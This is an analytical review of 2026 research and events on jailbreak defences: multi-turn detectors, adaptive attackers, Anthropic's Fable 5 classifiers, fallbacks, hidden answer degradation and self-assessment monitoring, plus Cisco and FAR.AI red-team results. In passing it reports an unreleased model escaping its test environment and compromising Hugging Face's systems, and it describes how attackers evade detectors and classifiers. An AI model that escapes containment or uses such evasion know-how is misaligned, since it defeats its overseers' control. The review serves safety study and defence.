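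Ma and colleagues also shuffled the earlier turns before the analysis of intent. The success rate of the easier attack rose from 0.7 to 1.3 per cent on Qwen and from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent on Llama. They take this to confirm that THRD uses the order of the conversation. The small size of the change also suggests that the content of the earlier turns is enough to reveal most attacks in any order.

THRD is too slow for ordinary chat in its present form. On a single consumer graphics card, it added about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 on Llama. Analyzing the conversation history took most of that time, and will take longer as conversations grow.

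*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticizes THRD and TurnGate for reading the whole conversation but then reducing it to a single score. This criticism applies to any system that combines separate ratings, because two very different conversations can have the same total. It applies less to TurnGate, which processes the full text, including the order of the turns, before it decides. Every detector must eventually pass or block, so some information is always lost at that step.

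### A small detector for long conversations

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Zscaler, focuses mainly on speed. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, use a mechanism called attention, which compares every token with every other token. A conversation of 24 messages and replies, each 256 tokens long, requires 6,144², or about 38 million, comparisons in each layer. A detector that processes each text separately needs only 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million.

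Their detector therefore works on two levels:

1. A small language model reads each message or reply separately. It produces a summary vector, which is a list of 768 numbers, and a vector for every token.
2. A second network compares the summaries with one another, which lets it detect patterns such as escalation or a return to a refused subject.
3. The same network can also look up individual tokens in any message, in case the evidence lies in a particular phrase.
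4. It combines the results into a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak, and flags the conversation if the probability exceeds a threshold.

The training set contained 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. The test set had 14,038 others, 8,182 safe and 5,856 jailbreaks, from public collections and artificial conversations. The detector found 92.1 per cent of the jailbreaks (its recall), and 95.9 per cent of the conversations it flagged were jailbreaks (its precision). F1 combines the two:

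F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.94,

or 0.9394 before rounding. In absolute terms, the detector missed about 465 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 230 safe conversations, a false positive rate of 2.8 per cent.

The strongest competitor, Claude Opus 4.7, found 78.3 per cent of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent of the safe conversations. Hu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.8691 for it, but the F1 calculated from their precision and recall figures is 0.84, so the detector's lead may be larger than they state. However, the detector had been trained on nearly 100,000 labelled examples of the kinds of attack in the test, while Opus 4.7 is a general model that had not been trained on those labels. Some of the safe conversations in the training and test sets came from the same public collections, although the researchers removed duplicates. The result shows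 that a small specialized model can beat a large general one on familiar types of attack, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

The detector's high precision also depends on how common jailbreaks are. They made up 42 per cent of the test set but are surely much rarer in ordinary use. If one conversation in 1,000 were a jailbreak, then in a million conversations the detector would catch 921 of the 1,000 jailbreaks and wrongly flag about 28,000 safe conversations. Only about 3 per cent of its flags would be correct. It could still serve as the inexpensive screening stage of a cascade, but a service that blocked every flagged conversation would turn away thousands of honest users.

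Removing parts of the detector showed that comparing summaries helps it find attacks, while looking up individual tokens helps it avoid flagging harmless conversations. When the network could compare summaries but not look up tokens, it still found 90.8 per cent of the jailbreaks, but false positives nearly doubled to 5.1 per cent. Hu and colleagues explain that the overall pattern of an attack resembles that of a harmless conversation in which someone asks for instructions. With token lookup but no comparison of summaries, the detector found only 78.3 per cent of the jailbreaks. A plain average of all the summaries did worst, finding 75.6 per cent, because it diluted the few messages that mattered.

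The test did not show how early the detector would have raised an alarm. The detector judged each conversation after it had ended, with only the last reply left out, and a jailbreak counted as detected even if an earlier reply had already contained harmful content. The detector also keeps only the most recent 24 messages and replies and cuts each one off at 256 tokens, so it loses part of any longer conversation.

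### The shape of a conversation

Hu and colleagues found that their detector gave later messages more weight in jailbreaks than in safe conversations. They take this as a sign that it had learned to recognize escalation. However, the jailbreaks and safe conversations may also have differed in length, and a June 2026 study shows how misleading length can be.

*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) treats a conversation as a path. It converts every message and reply into a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where texts with similar words or meanings lie close together, and then measures the path through those points. One measure is directness, which is the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the path's total length. If a path has a step of length 3 followed by a step of length 4 at a right angle, its total length is 7 and it ends a distance of 5 from its start, so its directness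 is 5/7, or about 0.71. Other measures describe how much the steps vary, whether the path returns to earlier regions and whether unusual jumps come early or late.

Researchers simulated 7,525 gradually escalating attacks on four open models, and 69.6 per cent succeeded. They then trained simple classifiers to tell the successful attacks from the failed ones. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen successful attack higher than a randomly chosen failed one.

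Ozmen and Majumdar estimate that conversation length accounted for about 95 per cent of the original ability to separate successful attacks from failed ones. Successful attacks stopped after an average of 3.3 turns, whereas failed ones continued to the limit of eight. Removing the number of turns from the data made no difference, because path length carried the same information. When they used only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

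The remaining signal appears early, and the AUROC was still 0.61 with only the first two turns. Llama Guard 4, which judges content, did no better than chance without the last two of the six turns. But the geometric signal is too weak to justify blocking anyone. At best, about 32 per cent of the attacks that the classifier predicted would succeed did so. It also flagged about 40 per cent of the failed attacks, a figure calculated from its precision and recall.

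A more basic limitation is that *PsychoPass* included no harmless conversations. It shows that successful and failed attacks take slightly different paths, but it cannot give a false positive rate for ordinary users or show that attacks differ from normal conversation. It also covers only one attack strategy. Its most useful lesson is that anyone who compares conversations of different lengths should also report the result with the lengths made equal.

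### Attackers who know the detector

A fixed set of recorded attacks can't show how a detector performs once attackers adapt to it. Anthropic's red-teamers could adapt, because they submitted prompts to the live system and could revise them after each refusal. In the later campaigns, they also had sample questions and the grading criteria. Like real attackers, they did not have the classifiers' weights. The red-teaming was therefore more realistic than the academic tests, although its results depend on the attackers' skill and tools, as the experts who broke the cascade showed.

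Shen and colleagues tested TurnGate against an automated attacker that changed course after a block. Like the attackers that D-Judge misled, it learned from each reply. With one round of five attempts per goal, it succeeded for 26 per cent of goals, and with five rounds for just under 68 per cent. If the rounds were independent, a 26 per cent chance in each would give

1 − 0.74⁵ = 78 per cent.

The measured rate was somewhat lower, as expected when goals differ in difficulty. TurnGate still did better than the alternatives. With five rounds, attackers achieved nearly 77 per cent of their goals against one alternative, a monitor that infers the user's intention, and Qwen Guard offered little more protection than no defence.

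The attack program used in this test had also generated TurnGate's training data, which favoured TurnGate. Against a different program, TurnGate reduced attacks by less. The test also helped the attacker, because blocks had no consequences. A commercial provider can suspend an account after repeated blocks, which would make 25 attempts per goal much harder. Neither version of the attacker tried to exploit the detector's scores directly, so the test measures the effect of persistence but not of full knowledge of the detector.

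THRD also held up well against automated attackers that adapted to its replies. But those attacks weren't designed specifically for THRD, and Ma and colleagues warn that attacks tailored to its instructions or scoring could make it less effective. Hu and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) studies a detector that compares conversations with a fixed "unsafe" direction inside the model. The paper assumes that the attacker doesn't know this direction and claims no robustness against one who does. Keeping a detector's details secret offers some protection, but if a provider deployed a published detector unchanged, attackers could practise on their own copy.

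*TRACE* (2026) argues that existing multi-turn defences mostly recognize conversations that resemble the attacks in their training data. TurnGate's losses on unfamiliar subjects and its smaller gain against an unfamiliar attack program support this. *TRACE* tries to avoid the problem by training a model to explicitly weigh two hypotheses about the dialogue before it responds.

Statistical guarantees face a similar difficulty. *Conf-Guard* (2026), from November, uses conformal prediction, a method that sets a detector's threshold from a sample of conversations to keep its error rate within a chosen limit. Such guarantees normally require later conversations to resemble the sample, but an attacker who studies the detector has an incentive to make them different. The paper usefully measures false positives as the share of harmless conversations that the safeguard stops at any point. This share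 can be much higher than the rate per query. If a system has an independent 0.05 per cent chance of refusing each harmless query, it will interrupt about 0.5 per cent of harmless ten-turn conversations.

Attackers who split a harmful aim across several conversations or accounts can escape all of these detectors. To catch them, *TwinGate* (2026) looks for related requests in traffic that the provider cannot trace to individual users. In its tests, the system receives only pieces of the harmful aim, and an aim counts as detected if the system intercepts at least one piece. This standard is generous because the attacker may already have answers to the others.

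## June to November 2026: blocked requests handed to a weaker model

If a safeguard that reads the whole conversation stops the exchange whenever it flags a request, an honest user flagged by mistake gets no answer. In 2025 Anthropic tried a milder response. When the filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 interrupted a conversation, the user could continue it with Sonnet 4, a lower-risk model, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic made the handover automatic with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user saw a notice about the switch.

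### The launch and the hidden limits

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In April, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos was too good at hacking for general release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. In June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. It released Fable 5 to the public and relied mainly on classifiers to block access to the model's hacking abilities.

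Anthropic put the fallback rate at launch below 5 per cent, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The rate varied widely between users because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. The day after the launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was passed to the weaker model. The same question soon received a normal answer.

Under one safeguard, when a request appeared to concern the development of leading AI models, Fable 5 still replied, but Anthropic reduced the quality of the reply without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

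The secrecy of the restriction angered researchers more than its size. Someone who receives a deliberately weakened answer may think it is the best the model can do, and then publish a misleading benchmark result or give up on a sound idea. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and argued that it supported the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

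Anthropic apologized within about a day and replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. It had chosen hidden limits because they could target requests more narrowly, with very few false positives, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*. A visible safeguard is easier to get around, so its classifier has to cover a wider range of requests. An attacker can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, and automated attacks depend on this kind of feedback.

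The trade-off was real, but hiding the safeguard left the burden on honest users, who could not detect or report errors. Making the safeguard visible solved that problem but led to more false positives. It did not resolve Howard's objection, because the restriction remained.

### Refusals and classifiers as separate barriers

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and published screenshots of replies on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Anthropic disputed the claim in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A spokesperson said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing despite its conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models. The strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, so overcoming its refusals does not disable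 them. Anthropic also found that some of the replies had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

The technical part of this argument is sound, but the separation helps only with subjects the classifiers cover. On other subjects, the trained refusal is the main barrier, so getting past it matters.

Pliny relied on the screenshots, which were supposed to show that the replies were useful. The dispute was partly about how much help a reply must give before it counts as evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic's response set a high threshold, requiring meaningful help with activities such as developing biological weapons. Three weeks later, *Redeploying Fable 5* defined jailbreaks more broadly as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and counted training the model to decline as one of those safeguards. By that definition, Pliny's result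 would be a jailbreak, though perhaps a minor one.

### Restriction and return

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of their report, it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The controls required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

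Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. In its tests, several weaker models, among them Kimi K2.7 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. But the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* points out that the safeguards were supposed to block this type of use.

These positions are compatible, because a classifier can fail at its task without its failure giving anyone a new ability. But Anthropic's comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it is weaker evidence about what the same technique might have obtained against harder targets, where the gap between Fable 5 and other models would be larger.

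The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with an improved classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. That figure applies only to that technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks others. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

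The new classifier used to restore access flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so it also inconvenienced developers with no interest in hacking.

### The safety margin

Anthropic expected many of these errors because it had given Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. A simple calculation shows why a company might deliberately block requests that are probably harmless. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

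p × H > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as

p > C / (C + H).

If answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should block every request with more than a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. That includes a request that is 98 per cent likely to be harmless, which falls within the safety margin.

A fallback lowers C, because the user still gets an answer. If it cuts C to a fifth, the threshold in this example falls from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. A company with a fallback can therefore justify blocking more harmless requests than one that simply refuses, and its users may be interrupted more often but less seriously.

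The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. An attack that slightly shifts the classifier's judgment may get answers to requests within the margin, but not to the clearly dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic said the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of this kind. It considers narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, more serious, and universal jailbreaks the most serious.

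In July, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity use that its classifiers try to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known legitimate users |
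| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, reverse engineering of malware | Allow, though some false positives will occur |

High-risk dual use includes the daily work of many security professionals, whose requests can look exactly like a criminal's. A classifier cannot tell from the text who is asking or what authorization they have. Better training can reduce the classifier's errors in the benign category, but it cannot solve this problem.

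The boundary between the two dual-use categories also changes over time. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. Once those models can find those vulnerabilities too, the same request belongs in the low-risk category.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute over Amazon's report had shown that companies and governments had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic began drafting one. The proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on four axes:

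- **Capability gain.** How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools and information already available? The highest score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth.** On how many different targets, tasks or types of attack does the same technique work? A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
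- **Ease of weaponization.** How much effort and skill with language models does someone who already knows the technique need to produce a working attack?
- **Discoverability.** How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? A public one gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets 0.

Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example when no quick fix exists, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is.

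Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. The same output today would score zero, because attackers can now find the flaw with any scanner.

By Anthropic's account, the capability gain from Amazon's finding would be at or near zero, so the scale would probably have rated the report as trivial, even though it led the government to restrict two models. That rating may be right, but it depends on which models count as already available and on who tests them, and the developer has an interest in a low score. The baseline also rises as models across the industry improve. If several companies release models with the same dangerous ability, each can argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing.

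### Fewer biology fallbacks

On 7 August Anthropic released a new biology classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Students, healthcare professionals and patients asking about lab results could then use Fable 5 more freely.

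The original classifier had blocked nearly everything in biology, so the 85 per cent reduction started from a very high level. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but did not report how many harmful requests each version missed. The 85 per cent figure therefore measures a gain in convenience, not how much protection, if any, Anthropic gave up for it.

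Fable 5 still handed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. In Anthropic's example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only the request to isolate the toxin cannot easily distinguish drug research from an attempt to poison someone.

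### What false positives cost

With visible fallbacks, users know when they have received a weaker answer, but they still receive it. Some users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned in July. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmark tester found that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

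Anthropic quantified the effect in September, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. These models also share their weights, so a difference between their scores mostly reflects the safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Paddo writes that the tasks behind the loss were unrelated to cybersecurity, so even programmers who never work on cybersecurity can lose some of the model's ability.

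The fallback model is also a target. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own evaluations of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. This is partly intentional, because a successful attack on a weaker model should do less harm. But a fallback can also move an attack to a model that resists it less well, so the weaker model needs good safeguards of its own.

Security staff have a more urgent complaint. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes how analysts have to go back to manual work in the middle of an incident when a model refuses to help. Its main example is the July breach at Hugging Face, in which an unreleased OpenAI model, running without its usual guardrails for a test, escaped its test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. When a cloud model refused to help investigate, Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run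 itself. Few other companies could have made that change quickly, because hosting such models is part of Hugging Face's business.

Bianco argues that guardrails slow defenders while attackers choose a model that does not refuse them. He advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep another model ready. Anthropic's published categories include investigating a breach as benign use, so a similar refusal by Fable 5 would count as an error under them.

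The wider argument depends on the gap between open and closed models. Bianco believes open models are nearly as capable, in which case strict safeguards on closed ones mostly inconvenience defenders. But the safeguards keep something valuable from attackers if the best closed models can do things that no open model can. Anthropic claims this for Mythos 5, which it describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. Bianco's evidence for a general problem is also limited, since he relies mainly on one incident and gives no overall refusal rate.

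### Vetted access at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Companies can check who their users are and loosen safeguards only for legitimate experts. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards, and a separate verification programme covers higher-risk security work.

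Such schemes rely on evidence from outside the conversation, such as a person's employer. They work less well for independent researchers and small firms, who may find it harder to prove their credentials. An attacker with stolen keys may also gain the real customer's access. In June, Anthropic could not reliably verify even its users' nationality in real time, so a restriction on some users led to a suspension for all of them.

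On 26 June, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and delayed the wider release at the government's request, reportedly because of similar concerns about cybersecurity. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and objected to making it the long-term default. Anthropic's partners, by contrast, received a less restricted version of a model that the public could also use.

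After release, OpenAI's safeguards depend more on each account's record, so a history of risky requests can bring stricter treatment. This spares users with a clean record, but a security researcher whose normal work looks suspicious may face growing restrictions. A fallback, by contrast, responds to the individual request.

Google leaves more of the choice to developers, who set the Gemini API's adjustable filters themselves. This reduces unwanted blocks in products for specialists but makes developers responsible for choosing a suitable setting. These filters rate broad types of unsafe content, so they don't correspond directly to Anthropic's rules for individual security tasks.

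### Flags that block nothing

A safeguard can also flag a conversation without changing the reply. On 16 October Anthropic described such a method, which it had used since June, in a post by Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. It works as follows:

1. Claude answers the user as usual.
2. The system adds a short hidden instruction that asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation.
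3. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It adds a one-sentence explanation.
4. The system records the assessment outside the conversation, so neither the user nor Claude sees it in later turns.

Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory. A separate classifier would have to read everything again. The extra computation is less than 2 per cent, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

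Claude learned the task in two stages. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to conversations and wrote assessments. Anthropic trained Claude to imitate only these assessments, not the users' messages or Claude's replies, so that it would not learn to reproduce harmful content. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded correct formatting, correct judgments about harm and refusal, and priority scores close to those of the stronger model.

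On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they do not account for any misuse that both systems missed.

Even a false positive rate of 1 per cent is high when harmful conversations are rare. Assume that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and that the stronger classifier is always right. A million conversations then contain 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones.

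| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 78 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 22 | 989,901 |

The probability that a flagged conversation is harmful is

78 / (78 + 9,999) ≈ 0.8 per cent,

or about one in 129. If every flag caused a refusal, the service would turn away 128 harmless conversations for each harmful one it stopped. A mistaken flag in a review queue costs a little of the reviewers' time, and the user notices nothing.

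Reviewers can also combine flags from the same account. If a harmless user has 20 conversations, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false flag, the probability of three or more flags is only about 0.1 per cent. An account with 20 harmful conversations would almost certainly have more than three. Anthropic's system groups flags by organization every night, and accounts with several high-risk flags in a day go to the safety team, according to 凤凰网. But false flags are not independent in practice. A malware analyst may collect them every day, so a person still has to look at what the account is doing.

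Self-assessment performed poorly as a live block, reducing the attack success rate only from 79 to 54 per cent. An attacker who sees a block learns which message caused it and can try another. Background flags don't reveal this, and they don't weaken the answer, as the hidden limits in June did. Weakening answers was the main fault of those limits, but the site still calls background flagging secret surveillance of users in its headline.

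The method also seems to work better with more capable models. At the same false positive rate, the smallest of four models found about 16 per cent of violations and the largest 96 per cent, 凤凰网 reports. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category hardly fell. In actual use, self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. This suggests that the method can catch large-scale misuse that other safeguards miss, but it does not show how much misuse remains undetected.

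In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) questions whether a model that an attacker has just persuaded can judge the exchange fairly. A small separate classifier may understand less, but the attacker has not persuaded it. O'Shei thus uses Anthropic's June argument about independent classifiers as an objection to self-assessment. In the measured results, the model often identifies misuse after it has answered, but attackers could design prompts that also mislead the assessment. O'Shei recommends combining self-assessment with controls that the model cannot override. Anthropic uses it in a similar way, as one layer among several.

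Reviewing conversations afterwards requires keeping them, and some business customers do not let Anthropic keep theirs. On 24 November the company opened a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for these customers. The system looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stay in the customer's own cloud, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

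### The pause on general release

Anthropic also built an automated red-teaming system to find weaknesses in its live classifiers, and compared it with the bug bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The comparison covered eight questions on each of three generations of classifiers. Anthropic reported in an update to its safety roadmap that the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

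Such a system helps the developer find and fix weaknesses before an attacker finds them. It also makes the earlier human red-teaming results less reassuring, because a well-equipped automated attacker may need far less time to find a jailbreak than the hours people need.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause on the general release of new frontier models until the company's misuse filters improve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's measures as voluntary first steps towards the laws he wants, which would include requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the essay also announced a delay in training.

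Anthropic had released Fable 5 behind very broad filters and refined them while people used the model. In August it defended that choice, saying that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months, but in November it chose to wait.

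## 2026: what independent tests found

Most figures for the newer safeguards come from developers red-teaming their own models with their own questions. In 2026, several outside organizations each tested models from different companies under the same conditions. One found that almost nine in ten multi-turn attacks succeeded against one model, while another found two models that withstood every attack it tried. The tests measured different things, so these results conflict less than they appear to.

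### One message or a whole conversation

In May, Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026) published *Proprietary Problems*, which compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn tests, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies, contained 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or roughly 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. The researchers tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would add. They deliberately included many prompts that tend to succeed, so the success rates don't describe ordinary use.

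Each attack was labelled as either achieving its objective or failing. Conley and Chang took these labels from Cisco's existing evaluation process and did not review them. They don't say how much of the labelling people did or how often reviewers agreed. Their rates are shares of attacks, not of harmful goals. The table shows nine of the 15 models.

| Model | Single-turn attacks that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
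|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Single-turn results were a poor predictor of multi-turn results. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning did about equally badly against single prompts, but Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest. GPT-5.4 looked almost as resistant as Opus 4.5 on single prompts but was more than twice as vulnerable in multi-turn conversations.

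The difference between the two columns does not isolate the effect of additional turns, because Conley and Chang paired the results by model, not by harmful goal. Single prompts succeeded most often on subjects including hate speech and profanity, while multi-turn attacks succeeded most often on murder and the exploitation of people. Success against all three Nova models fell by 26 to 35 percentage points in the multi-turn half, which would be hard to explain if the number of turns were the only difference.

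For the statistical uncertainty, Conley and Chang use the standard formula for a proportion. If a share p of n attacks succeeds, the 95 per cent interval is p plus or minus

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

With about 466 attacks per model, this formula gives the multi-turn rates a margin of error of roughly 2 to 5 points. Six models with rates between 11.2 and 13.5 per cent are therefore effectively tied. The real margin is probably wider, because the formula treats attacks as independent, but each conversation accounted for nearly five of them. Using the 97 conversations as the sample size raises the margin to between 5 and 10 points. Even then, chance would be unlikely to produce the 13.5-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5.

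Attack success depended far more on the model than on the attacker's approach. Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five families, whose average success rates ranged only from 20 to 30 per cent. Within each family, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points.

Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about half. This is the cleanest comparison in the test, because the developer, the model and the attacks stayed the same. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, reasoning is off by default, so customers who don't change the setting get the weaker version. Chang told the site that product guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. The test did not measure how much guardrails reduce the risk.

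Two months later, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) described a test, reported by the Wall Street Journal, in which Cisco researchers asked chatbots about biological weapons. The researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, and the article gives success rates of up to 88 per cent. That top figure may not be a separate result about biology, because it matches Grok's rate across all subjects, the highest in the May report.

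### The cost of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, studied how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, most of them public, and built a toolkit that recombines them automatically. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave, reports about 1,500 combinations. Some were random, and an in-house expert guided the choice of others. The researchers tested four models with several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

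They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. To count as a success, a reply had to comply in substance, be relevant to the attacker's goal and cover points on a list written for that goal.

The results of such a test can be used in a simple model to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. If testing one combination costs c and a share q of combinations are universal jailbreaks, an attacker who tries them at random will spend c / q on average to find one. For example, if each test costs $10 and 30 out of 1,500 combinations work, q is 2 per cent and the average cost is $500. If none of the 1,500 works, q is unknown but probably below 3 / 1,500, or 0.2 per cent, so the average cost is probably above $5,000, by an unknown amount.

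*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the actual estimates, published on 29 July:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hundreds | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | Hundreds | $58 for an attack that worked in every domain, $24 for cyber alone |

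The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a lower limit that depends on the size of the search, not a known cost of jailbreaking them. The estimates for the two weakest models assume an attacker with little skill, and expert guidance raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold on some models.

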